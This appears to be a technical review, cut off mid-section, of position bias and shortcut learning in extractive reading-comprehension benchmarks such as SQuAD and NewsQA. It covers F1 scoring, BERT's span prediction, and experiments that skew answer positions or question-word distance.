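# Robustness of reading-comprehension evaluation to shifted answer positions and passage structure

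## How is reading comprehension scored, and where do the answers lie?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. A benchmark supplies passages, questions and reference answers, and researchers score a system by how closely its answers match the references. The test questions usually come from the same collection as the system's training questions. A system can therefore gain points by learning patterns in the collection, such as where in a passage the answers tend to appear, without the comprehension that the questions are meant to test. To measure how much a score depends on these patterns, researchers move the answer, or add, reorder or rewrite the sentences around it, and then score the system again.

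Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, with a passage about the weather. In paraphrase it runs:

> Precipitation is any product of condensed water vapor in the atmosphere that falls under gravity. Its main forms are drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail. Drops grow as smaller droplets collide with other droplets or ice crystals within a cloud.

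One question on the passage is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the reference answer is "gravity". Another lists five main forms of precipitation and asks for one more ("graupel"). A third asks where droplets collide with ice crystals ("within a cloud"). The system has to mark each answer in the passage as a span, which is an unbroken run of words. Researchers call this format extractive question answering.

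### Scoring an answer

Reading comprehension is usually scored with two measures, exact match and F1, which both run from 0 to 100. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The official SQuAD scoring script lowercases both answers and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them.

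Suppose a system answers the third question with "ice crystals within a cloud". Without the article, its answer has four words and the reference has two, and the two answers share "within" and "cloud". Precision, the share of the system's words that also stand in the reference, is 2/4 = 0.5. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the system found, is 2/2 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

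F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

An answer that only partly matches the reference can score 66.7 on F1 and 0 on exact match. When a question has several reference answers, the highest score against any of them counts, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) reported F1 rather than exact match because the boundaries of a reference answer can be arbitrary. For example, a system that selects "Charles III" when the reference is "King Charles III" deserves some credit.

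Neither measure depends on where the marked words appear in the passage. If the answer "gravity" appeared twice, a system could mark the irrelevant occurrence and still score 100.

People also score below 100. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one crowdworker's answer to each test question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, and got 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the mismatches were about where a phrase starts or ends ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). By late 2018 the human entry on the SQuAD leaderboard was 82.3 and 91.2, and the best system built on BERT, a model described below, had passed it with 87.4 and 93.2. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) noted in *Know What You Don't Know* that a human score based on one person's answers probably understates human accuracy. Some of the system's lead may come only from agreeing more closely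 with the references about where a phrase should end.

### Predicting a position

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a neural network that first trains on a large body of text by filling in hidden words, and then trains further on a particular task. For question answering, the network receives the question and the passage as one sequence and turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. (Strictly, the units are words or pieces of words.) Write Tᵢ for the vector of the i-th word. The second stage of training adds only two new vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The dot product S·Tᵢ is the score of word i as the start of the answer, and a softmax turns the scores of all the words in the passage into probabilities:

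Pᵢ = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

Suppose, for illustration, that "gravity" has a start score of 4, "graupel" 2, "within" 1, and every other word far below zero. The exponentials of the three scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability that the answer starts at "gravity" is 54.6/64.7, or about 0.84. The same formula with E in place of S gives each word's probability of being the end. A span from word i to word j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it starts. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and end.

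The target for each training question is thus a pair of positions. Counting words from the start of the passage above, the pair is (15, 15) for "gravity" and (41, 43) for "within a cloud". In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) say this design is popular because it is efficient, since the model chooses among the positions in one passage instead of all the words in a vocabulary. The weather passage has 43 words, compared with 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary.

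The formula does not favor any position, because it multiplies every Tᵢ by the same vector S. A positional preference can enter only through the word vectors. This is possible because BERT's input for each word is a sum of vectors, one of which encodes the word's position in the sequence.

Large language models instead write the answer piece by piece from their vocabulary, and their output contains no position. Ko and colleagues expected models of this kind to have less position bias (dependence of accuracy on where the answer lies when the content is the same), but left testing this to later work. The older measures can also give correct written answers low scores. "Precipitation falls because of gravity" is a correct reply to the first question, but it scores 0 on exact match and 33.3 on F1 because only one of its five words matches the reference answer.

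### The datasets and the older models

SQuAD 1.1 has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the paragraph in front of them. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. A system scores on these questions only by abstaining. BERT abstains by placing both the start and the end of the answer on a special marker in front of the input. Nearly half the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best model the researchers tried in 2018 got 66.3.

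Other datasets separate the writing of a question from the text that answers it. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed question writers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text, which produced 119,633 questions on 12,744 articles. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts and independently gathered evidence documents, about six per question. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) started from real queries to Google's search engine. Annotators marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer on a Wikipedia page if the page had them. The training set has 307,373 examples.

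Text length varies widely between datasets. In the versions that Sen and Saffari used, texts averaged 96 words in Natural Questions and 120 in SQuAD 2.0, compared with 709 in NewsQA and 746 in TriviaQA, where an answer can appear in many more positions.

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 multiple-choice questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, which need not repeat any words of the passage, and the score is accuracy. A RACE answer therefore has no start or end position in the passage, although the evidence for it may be in a particular part of it.

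Four models recur in the older experiments. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) presented BiDAF, a network of about 2.6 million parameters that matches each passage word against the question and the question against the passage. It picks the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities, which is equivalent to BERT's sum of scores. A single BiDAF model reached an F1 of 77.3 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set. BERT followed two years later, in versions with 110 and 340 million parameters. A single copy of the larger version, with some extra training on TriviaQA, reached 91.8 on the same test set.

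*XLNet* (2019) replaced BERT's first stage of training. According to *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Language Models on Extractive Question Answering* (2021), BERT's method ignores how hidden words depend on one another, and XLNet avoids this by predicting words in sequence while still learning from context on both sides. XLNet also encodes the relative positions of words. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had been trained too little, and with better settings they got the best results of the time on SQuAD and RACE. All four systems are now of historical interest, but much of the evidence on answer position comes from them.

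### Why a same-source test misses shared habits

SQuAD's creators sampled 536 Wikipedia articles and divided them at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so no test paragraph comes from a training article. For official scoring, teams submitted runnable code to be evaluated on a hidden test set, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explained in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*.

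These precautions work well against memorising. The logistic regression baseline in the 2016 SQuAD paper had an F1 of 91.7 on its training questions but 51.0 on the development questions. However, held-out questions cannot reveal when a model relies on patterns that the training and test data share. SQuAD's hidden test questions came from the same random draw of articles as the training questions, and from crowdworkers who followed the same instructions. Any pattern that arises from this shared origin and helps a model guess answers in the training set helps just as much in the test set. It therefore raises the in-distribution score, which is the score on test items drawn from the same source and constructed in the same way as the training items.

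That baseline used position explicitly. One group of its features counted the words inside a candidate span and to its left and right in the sentence, which biased the model towards common answer lengths and positions. Removing the group lowered F1 from 51.0 to 50.5, so these features helped only slightly.

Sen and Saffari tested a cruder rule. For a question that begins with "who", their program returned the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date, and for "where" the first location. On four of their five datasets, this reached more than 40% of the score of a trained BERT model. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it gives right answers on a dataset without the reading that the questions were meant to test. This rule uses both the type of the answer and its position in the passage, and the result does not separate their effects.

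Ko and colleagues counted where the answers in SQuAD 1.1 lie:

| Sentence containing the answer | Training questions | Share of 87,599 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28,263 | 32.3% |
| Second | 20,593 | 23.5% |
| Third | 15,567 | 17.8% |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 11.8% |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 14.4% |

The remaining 187 questions fall in none of the groups. In the development set, 3,637 of 10,570 answers (34.4%) lie in the first sentence, nearly the same share as in training. Part of the decline down the table is unavoidable because some passages have fewer than five sentences. A model can still use the uneven distribution. If the wording of a passage leaves two candidates equally likely, one in the first sentence and one in the fourth, the raw counts favor the first-sentence candidate by 2.7 to 1 in both the training and test sets.

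Using answer position as evidence is sensible for passages that resemble SQuAD's, but Ko and colleagues object that there is no guarantee that answers will be in the same places in the passages a system is given in use. They showed that models rely heavily on position when the skew in answer positions is extreme. SQuAD's ordinary skew is mild, so this result does not establish how much position contributes to a normal SQuAD score.

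### Changing the passage and keeping the answer

Experiments on this problem change either the position of the answer or the structure of the passage. In a position shift, answers lie in different places in training and test, or in two versions of a test. In a structure shift, researchers add, reorder or rewrite sentences, or lengthen the passage.

Changes in answer position and passage structure often occur together. Adding the sentence "Volcanic ash falls when the wind drops" to the end of the weather passage changes the structure but leaves "gravity" as word 15. The new sentence is a distractor because it resembles the question about falling precipitation but does not answer it. Putting the same sentence at the front also shifts the answer's position, since "gravity" becomes word 22. Researchers can shift the position without editing any passages by training a model on questions with answers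 in one part of the passage and testing it on questions with answers elsewhere.

The tests share the idea that a model's answer should stay the same when a change doesn't affect the correct answer. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) calls such changes label-preserved and distinguishes them from edits that alter the correct answer. Both kinds are necessary, because a program that gave the same answer to every question would never change its answer under a label-preserved change.

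We also need to check, for each question, that moving the answer sentence doesn't change the right answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions by hand in 2016 and judged that 13.6% required combining several sentences, for instance to work out what a pronoun refers to. For most of the others, moving the answer sentence should not change the answer. In the weather passage, though, the second sentence begins with "Its". If that sentence came first, the reader would see drizzle, sleet and hail listed before finding out what they are forms of.

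## What happens when training answers all sit in one part of the passage?

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of an extreme skew in answer positions by training BiDAF, BERT and XLNet only on the SQuAD 1.1 questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. They left the passages whole and scored the models on the ordinary development set.

A model with a third of the usual data would lose some accuracy wherever the answers lay. As a control, the researchers trained each model again on a random sample of the same size, with answers in every part of the passage. These are the F1 scores on the development set:

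| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 with answers in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |

Training on less data lowered BERT's score by only 3.57 points. Compared with training on the random sample, training on first-sentence answers lowered scores by 47.58 points for BERT, 42.60 for BiDAF and 43.05 for XLNet.

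In the weather passage, a model trained this way could still answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" because "gravity" is in the first sentence. Asked where droplets collide with ice crystals, it would probably choose "the atmosphere", a place in the first sentence, instead of "within a cloud" in the third.

### Splitting the score by position

BERT's 37.48 is an average of two very different results. When trained on first-sentence answers, BERT scored 85.81 on development questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.12 on the rest, where only 7.14% of its answers were exact matches. BiDAF scored 72.91 and 4.34 on the same two groups, with under 1% exact matches outside the first sentence.

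The first sentence holds 34.41% of the development answers, so BERT's total is

0.3441 × 85.81 + 0.6559 × 12.12 = 29.53 + 7.95 = 37.48

More generally, if a share p of the test answers lies in the first sentence, and accuracy within each group stays the same, the total is

F1 = 85.81p + 12.12(1 − p) = 12.12 + 73.69p

On a test with 80% of answers in the first sentence, the same model would score 71.07, nearly twice as much, without being any better at reading. If the test set had been collected like the training set, with every answer in the first sentence, the model would have scored 85.81. That is slightly higher than BERT's score on the whole development set after training on the random sample, so the score alone would not have revealed a problem.

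The same arithmetic shows that the XLNet results are inconsistent. Ko and colleagues report 87.24 on first-sentence answers and 16.77 on the rest, which gives a total of 41.0, but the published total is 45.27. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong. They credit XLNet's relative position encoding with reducing the bias to some extent. If the correct total is 41.0, XLNet lost 47.3 points against its random sample, almost the same as BERT, and the evidence that the encoding helps is much weaker.

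They did not publish the split for models trained on the random sample, so their tables don't show how well an ordinary model of that size does on each group. Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, filled this gap by repeating the experiment with two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant with different pretraining. Their sentence splitter placed 27,929 training answers in the first sentence, and their random sample was the same size.

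| Model | First-sentence training: F1 on first-sentence answers | First-sentence training: F1 on other answers | Random sample: F1 on first-sentence answers | Random sample: F1 on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 87.3 | 17.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| BERT large | 90.9 | 17.5 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 91.6 | 34.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 93.8 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| SpanBERT base | 90.3 | 26.0 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
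| SpanBERT large | 92.6 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

Training only on questions answered in the first sentence raised average scores on such questions by 0.8 points and lowered them by 66.9 points on questions answered elsewhere. The larger models were no more robust. Large RoBERTa and large SpanBERT scored lower than their base versions on questions answered elsewhere, although they scored higher in every other column.

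### Later sentences and other datasets

Ko and colleagues then trained the models on answers from later sentences, again testing on the whole development set:

| Sentence with the training answers | Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| Third | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

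BERT improves down the table even though the training sets mostly get smaller, probably because sentences vary in length. The first sentence always starts at the first word, but the fourth might start at word 50 in one passage and word 110 in another, so answers from the fourth sentence are spread over a wider range of word positions. The last group also covers several sentences, which widens the range further. BiDAF does not improve in the same way. It lacks BERT's first stage of training, so the smaller training sets may have hurt it more.

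These groups have no random sample of matching size, so it is hard to say how much of each loss is due to position. A rough substitute is the BERT that the researchers debiased (trained not to rely on position) using the same questions. It scored 80.36 with second-sentence answers and 72.30 with answers from the fifth sentence onwards. BERT could therefore learn far more from the second-sentence questions than its score of 43.14 without debiasing suggests. For the last group, the scores with and without debiasing differ by less than 6 points.

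For NewsQA and Natural Questions, the researchers compared BERT trained on questions answered in the first sentence with BERT trained on questions answered in any later sentence. Each training set had 17,000 questions for NewsQA and 40,000 for Natural Questions. They also shortened the NewsQA articles to under 300 words. On NewsQA, BERT reached an F1 of 27.99 with first-sentence training, 56.15 with later-sentence training, and 69.94 with the full training set. The two smaller sets are equal in size, so the 28-point difference between them must come from their questions. The full set's higher score is partly due to its larger size.

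The order was reversed on Natural Questions, where training on first-sentence answers gave 56.79, compared with 49.59 for later-sentence answers and 78.79 for the full set. By the calculation above, a test set with many first-sentence answers would produce this result, but only the total scores are available for this dataset. The training labels are also skewed towards the start of the passage, because the researchers used the first occurrence of any answer that appeared more than once.

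### Cutting and shuffling the training passages

Two further experiments by Ko and colleagues provide evidence against the explanation that questions about first sentences are simply poor training material, perhaps because first sentences tend to be definitions. They kept the same first-sentence questions but either cut each training passage after its first sentence or shuffled the order of its sentences. They left the test passages whole.

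Cutting the passages raised BERT's F1 from 37.48 to 81.18, and shuffling them raised it to 81.90. Either change recovered more than 90% of the loss relative to the random sample. BiDAF rose to 63.21 with cutting and 65.20 with shuffling, and XLNet rose to 82.84 with cutting and 86.18 with shuffling.

Shuffling helps because it spreads the answers over the whole passage. The effect of cutting is more surprising, because the answers stay at the same early word positions. Ko and colleagues conclude that an answer's position matters relative to the length of the input. The softmax formula for start positions suggests how this works. Suppose a passage has five sentences of 25 words each, with the answer in the first, and the model has no information about the answer. If it spreads its probability evenly over the passage, the correct starting word gets 1/125. If it spreads its probability over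 only the first sentence, the correct word gets 1/25, and the log-probability that training maximizes goes up by ln 5, or about 1.6. When the passage is only 25 words long, there are no later sentences to rule out, so preferring the first sentence doesn't raise this probability. The model has to use the wording of the question to choose among the words, and what it learns from this also works on later sentences in the test.

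Neither cutting training passages short nor shuffling their sentences is a satisfactory remedy. The researchers point out that a model trained on such passages could still pick up finer patterns, such as the position of a word within a sentence, and can't learn to combine information from several sentences.

### Inside BERT's layers

BERT revises its word vectors in a series of layers, each bringing in more of the surrounding text. Ko and colleagues measured how much of the original word is left after each layer, using the cosine similarity between the word's initial embedding and its later vector. This similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged it at each position over the development passages for BERT trained on all of SQuAD, BERT trained on first-sentence answers, and BERT with no question-answering training.

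At the last layer, the model trained on first-sentence answers had higher similarity at the front of the passage than the model trained on all of SQuAD, and the similarity dropped after the first few words. The rank correlation between this similarity and each word's score as the start of the answer was also much higher in the model trained on first-sentence answers, especially in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that this model's predictions rely heavily on information from the first few words.

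This shows where the bias is visible in the network, but the uneven similarity may be a symptom of the bias rather than its cause. When the researchers added a training penalty that pushed last-layer similarity to be even across positions, F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose only from 12.12 to 15.72. If uneven similarity were the main cause of the failure, the penalty would probably have helped more.

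### Front and back halves

In *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022) used a less severe test than restricting answers to a single sentence. They split the questions of SQuAD 1.1 and NewsQA into a front half and a back half at the median answer position, measured separately in characters, words and sentences. The median answer starts at character 262, word 46 or the second sentence in SQuAD, and at character 358, word 67 or the third sentence in NewsQA. They trained BERT on either the front or the back half, using between 500 and 25,000 questions, and plotted the ratio of the two models' scores on each half of the test set.

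Large differences between answer positions remained in both datasets as the training sets grew. If position made no difference, the ratio would have approached 1, as it did when the same researchers divided the questions by passage length. The front model did much better on front answers and the back model on back answers, so models do not always favor the beginning of a passage.

The effect was stronger for the divisions by character and word than for the division by sentence. Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's position vectors encode word positions rather than sentence positions. The division by sentence also separates word positions slightly less. In SQuAD, the average answer starts at word 26 in the front half and word 95 in the back half when the division is by sentence, compared with words 19 and 93 when it is by word.

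The two halves also differ in ways other than answer position. In SQuAD (divided by character), passages average 131 words in the back half and 109 in the front, though passage length by itself had little effect. In NewsQA, answers average 4.75 words in the back half and 3.28 in the front, and questions about people and groups make up 23% of the back half and 37% of the front. Lyu and colleagues found that training on the wrong answer length or question type also lowers scores, so some of the NewsQA difference may have nothing to do with position. SQuAD's result is clearer evidence of a position effect because its halves are similar in both respects (answers average 3.26 and 3.06 words, and 21% and 20% of questions are about people).

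### Models that write their answers

All of these models predict start and end positions, and Ko and colleagues treated this format as the source of the problem. Later experiments suggest that a model that writes its answers instead can also pick up a skew in its training data. In *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, FlanT5-large, on questions from conversations. In these datasets, the text that supports an answer is often close to the text that supported the previous one. On the dataset CANARD, training raised the ROUGE-L score, which measures words shared with the reference answer in the same order, from 34.0 to 67.5 for test questions with this pattern, but only from 17.3 to 20.8 for the others. The other questions were already harder before training, which may explain some of the difference. On another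 dataset, CoQAR, the gains were closer, at 17.2 points for questions with the pattern and 12.1 for the others.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied the bias without natural language. They gave small networks a sequence of eight labelled items and asked for the label of a ninth, which belonged to the same class as one of the eight. When the matching item was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings did well at both ends of the sequence and worst in the middle. This pattern did not appear when the matching item could be anywhere in training. The networks output labels, so a model doesn't have to predict positions to develop the bias.

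*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models that reason at length before answering show almost no position bias in multiple-choice and multi-document tests.

### The ordinary skew of a dataset

BERT shows no sign of the bias when trained on all of SQuAD. Ko and colleagues report an F1 of 88.68 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.61 on the others. The experiment that trained on first-sentence answers therefore shows a vulnerability to extreme skew, but it doesn't show that answer position inflated ordinary SQuAD scores.

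Equal scores on two groups of different questions don't quite prove that BERT ignores position, because first-sentence questions could be harder and a preference for the first sentence could make up the difference. But when the researchers used their debiasing methods on the full training set, the total score was 88.44 or 88.87, depending on the method, compared with 88.63 without them. If position had been contributing much to the score, training against it should have changed the score more.

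The mix of answer positions in SQuAD may keep a model from learning to look only in the first sentence. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share with answers outside the first sentence (anti-shortcut examples). When that share was zero, BERT did far better on first-sentence answers than on the rest. The difference disappeared when the share reached about 0.7, and above that the score on first-sentence answers fell. The share in the full SQuAD training set is 0.68, close to the point where BERT does equally well on both groups.

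Other datasets have a stronger skew, and ordinary scores on them do seem to be too high. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) studied MS MARCO, a collection of questions and web passages in which answers are heavily concentrated near the front of the passage. The models ranked passages by how well they answer a question and were scored with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top. To even out the answer positions, the researchers cut each test passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. The score fell from 0.432 to 0.395 for a BERT model that reads the question and passage together, and from 0.373 to 0.329 for one that reads them separately.

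Cutting a passage in the middle of a sentence could itself lower scores. But on SQuAD, where answer positions are spread much more evenly, the same operation lowered the first of these models' scores only from 0.908 to 0.902, so most of the loss on MS MARCO is probably due to position. Ranking passages is a different task from marking a span, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to extractive question answering.

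In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (2026), Yu, Han and Park trained eight pretrained models to rank documents by comparing each document's vector with the query's. The relevant text lay in the first, middle or last third of the training documents, or was spread evenly over all three. All eight models came to favor the part that held the relevant text in training, although they differ in how they encode position and one has no explicit position encoding.

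On FEVER, an existing benchmark where the relevant text is mostly near the beginning, models trained only on answers near the beginning averaged 0.491, while models trained on answers in all positions averaged 0.357. On SciFact, an existing benchmark where the relevant text is more spread out, the averages were 0.351 and 0.393, respectively. Someone choosing between these models by their FEVER scores would pick the ones that do worse when the relevant text comes late in a document.

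## Which positional cues do models learn, and why so readily?

An answer has a position in the passage, counted in sentences or words from the start, and a position relative to the question's words. In the weather passage, "gravity" comes 14 words after "precipitation", which also appears in the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" Adding a sentence at the front of the passage moves "gravity" further from the start but leaves it 14 words after "precipitation". A test that only moves answers within the passage can therefore miss a model's reliance on the distance between the answer and the question's words.

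### Distance from the question's words

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, measured this distance with a signed number, d. For each word in the text that also appears in the question, they took its position minus the position of the nearest word in the answer. This distance is negative if the word comes before the answer, positive if it comes after, and 0 if it is inside the answer. The value of d is the distance closest to zero.

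One of their SQuAD examples is the question "How often is Notre Dame's the Juggler published?" The passage reads "The other magazine, The Juggler, is released twice a year", and the answer is "twice", the eighth word. The closest word shared with the question is "is", the sixth word, so d = 6 − 8 = −2. "Juggler", the fifth word, is also shared but is farther away, at 5 − 8 = −3.

Words like "is" count because they can also be clues for a reader, but counting them makes d a rough measure. In another example, the question asks in what year Notre Dame first granted doctorate degrees, and the answer is "1924". The word "in" comes just before the answer, so d = −1, but the nearest shared word with much meaning, "degrees", is seven words after the answer.

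Most SQuAD answers contain a shared word or are next to one. In the training set, 21,266 questions have d = 0 and 30,003 have d = ±1, together 58.5% of the total. In NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, d also clusters around zero, though the distributions differ.

The researchers trained BERT on four subsets of SQuAD, each limited to certain values of d, and scored it separately at each distance in the development set. These are the F1 scores:

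| Training questions | d ≤ −3 | d = −2 | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.19 | 90.82 | 90.25 | 86.47 | 92.49 | 90.14 | 81.43 |
| d ≤ −1 (33,256) | 78.17 | 88.34 | 88.38 | 67.82 | 71.62 | 77.22 | 69.54 |
| d = 1 or −1 (30,003) | 65.62 | 77.69 | 88.70 | 69.96 | 90.88 | 80.84 | 66.42 |
| d = 0 (21,266) | 60.75 | 67.94 | 73.11 | 82.85 | 67.72 | 64.74 | 52.88 |
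| d ≥ 1 (25,191) | 68.03 | 74.63 | 74.08 | 63.21 | 90.28 | 89.44 | 75.42 |

After training only on questions with d = 0, BERT scored 82.85 on questions of that kind. On questions with d of 3 or more, it scored 52.88, compared with 81.43 after full training. There is no random sample of the same size for comparison, but the distances included in each subset can serve as a control for the smaller training set. Compared with full training, BERT scored 0.7 to 6.0 points lower at the distances included in the subset it was trained on, and 9.3 to 28.6 points lower at the distances missing from it.

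Answer length may also explain some of the loss after training on d = 0. An answer that contains a word from the question is probably longer than average, since a long phrase is more likely to include "the" or "of", and training on answers of the wrong length also lowers scores.

Even the worst score in the table is far above the 12.12 that BERT scored on answers outside the first sentence after training only on answers inside it. One likely reason is that relative position narrows down the possible answers less than sentence position does. A passage can contain many words from the question, so a model that looks next to shared words still has to choose among them.

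### The gap that remains after full training

With the full training set, BERT scored above 90 when the answer was one or two words from the nearest word shared by the question and passage, and about eight points lower when it was three or more words away. Long distances are rarer in training, which could explain the gap, but questions whose answers are far from any shared word might also be harder for any reader.

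In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) used people's answers to separate these explanations. They split the SQuAD development set at a distance of seven words, which put 1,651 of the 10,570 questions in the group where models did worse. To avoid counting chance differences, they repeatedly sampled both groups and measured only the gap between the two ranges of scores. They then did the same for SQuAD's human annotators, scoring their answers against one another. Of the features they tested, only answer length considerably affected people's scores. Most of the models' gap on distance therefore seems to come from what the models learned. However, agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because people can agree on an answer that took them a long time to find.

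More capable models depend less on distance. Using the same method on models trained on SQuAD, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* that BERT lost at least 11.57% of its accuracy on questions whose answers are far from the question's words. The loss was 7.74% for the base version of RoBERTa, 5.11% for the large version and 4.13% for T5-large, which writes its answers instead of marking them in the passage.

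Large language models can also have trouble when the question and the evidence share no words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested them on such questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32K tokens. The paper attributes such declines to the difficulty of finding relevant text in a long input without matching words.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked newer models to cite the lines behind their answers to questions from the same benchmark. One question asks which character can't eat brandade, a fish dish, and the evidence is a line saying that Stuart has been vegan for years. When the text also stated the fact linking the question to the evidence, Gemini 3 Flash cited the line about the character 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.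 The difficulty has nearly disappeared in some models, but not in all.

### Which shortcut do models learn first?

A SQuAD question often allows several shortcuts at once. In the study that varied the share of answers outside the first sentence, Shinoda and colleagues also compared three of them:

- **Answer position:** take the answer from the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** take it from the sentence that has the longest run of words in common with the question.
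- **Answer type:** take the only name, date or other entity in the passage of the type that the question asks for.

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which all three shortcuts work, so the training data gave no reason to prefer one over another. They then tested the models on questions for which only one works. These invented examples show the idea:

| Passage | Question | Answer | What works |
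|---|---|---|---|
| The old mill opened in 1820. It made paper. | When was it that the old mill opened? | 1820 | All three |
| The mill opened in 1820. A fire closed the old mill in 1851. | When did the old mill start work? | 1820 | Answer position |
| The mill opened in 1820. A fire closed the old mill in 1851. | When did a fire close the old mill? | 1851 | Word matching |
| The old mill stands by a river. It opened in 1820. | When did the old mill open? | 1820 | Answer type |

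A model that had learned only to look in the first sentence would do well on questions like the second and badly on the last two.

On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models scored highest throughout training on the questions that only the answer-position shortcut solves. Their scores on these questions rose steeply in the first several hundred steps. Questions answered in the first sentence don't seem to be easier in general, since BERT does equally well on them and on other questions after training on all of SQuAD. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that the models learned the position shortcut more readily than the other two.

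BERT and RoBERTa learned to use a mixture of answer position, word matching and answer type. Both did better on questions where only word matching or only answer type works than on questions where none of the three works. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions where none works. The two models have the same architecture, so this difference must come from pretraining.

Models can learn one shortcut first and later rely more on another. The researchers compared two shortcuts for multiple-choice questions. One is to choose the option with the largest share of words from the passage and question, and the other is to choose an option that contains a particular telltale word, such as "and", which is unusually common in correct options in RACE. The models relied more on overlap early in training and more on the telltale word by the end. The researchers suggest that BERT and RoBERTa can recognize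 overlapping words from the start, whereas a model needs hundreds of steps to gather the statistics on a single word.

### Flat regions of the loss

To find out why some shortcuts are easier to learn, Shinoda and colleagues looked at the loss, the penalty that training reduces. We can picture the loss as a landscape where each point is a setting of the model's parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill, and it is more likely to end in a wide, flat valley than a narrow one because a wide valley contains many settings that work about equally well.

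For each shortcut, the researchers trained a model on questions where only that shortcut works. They then changed the model's parameters along two random directions and plotted the loss on questions where all the shortcuts work. The models that used answer position tended to lie in flatter and deeper valleys of the loss surface than those that used word matching or answer type. In multiple choice, the same was true of models that used the telltale word.

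The comparison follows an earlier experiment on images. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures that could be classified equally well by any of several cues. The networks preferred simple cues such as color. Solutions based on these cues lay in relatively flat regions of the loss surface and were far more common among the possible parameter settings. On this account, many different settings can implement a cue that has a short description.

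The loss-landscape evidence for question answering is only suggestive. A plot along two directions covers very little of BERT's parameter space. The plots also don't give a numerical measure of flatness, so the researchers used one they could calculate.

### Description length

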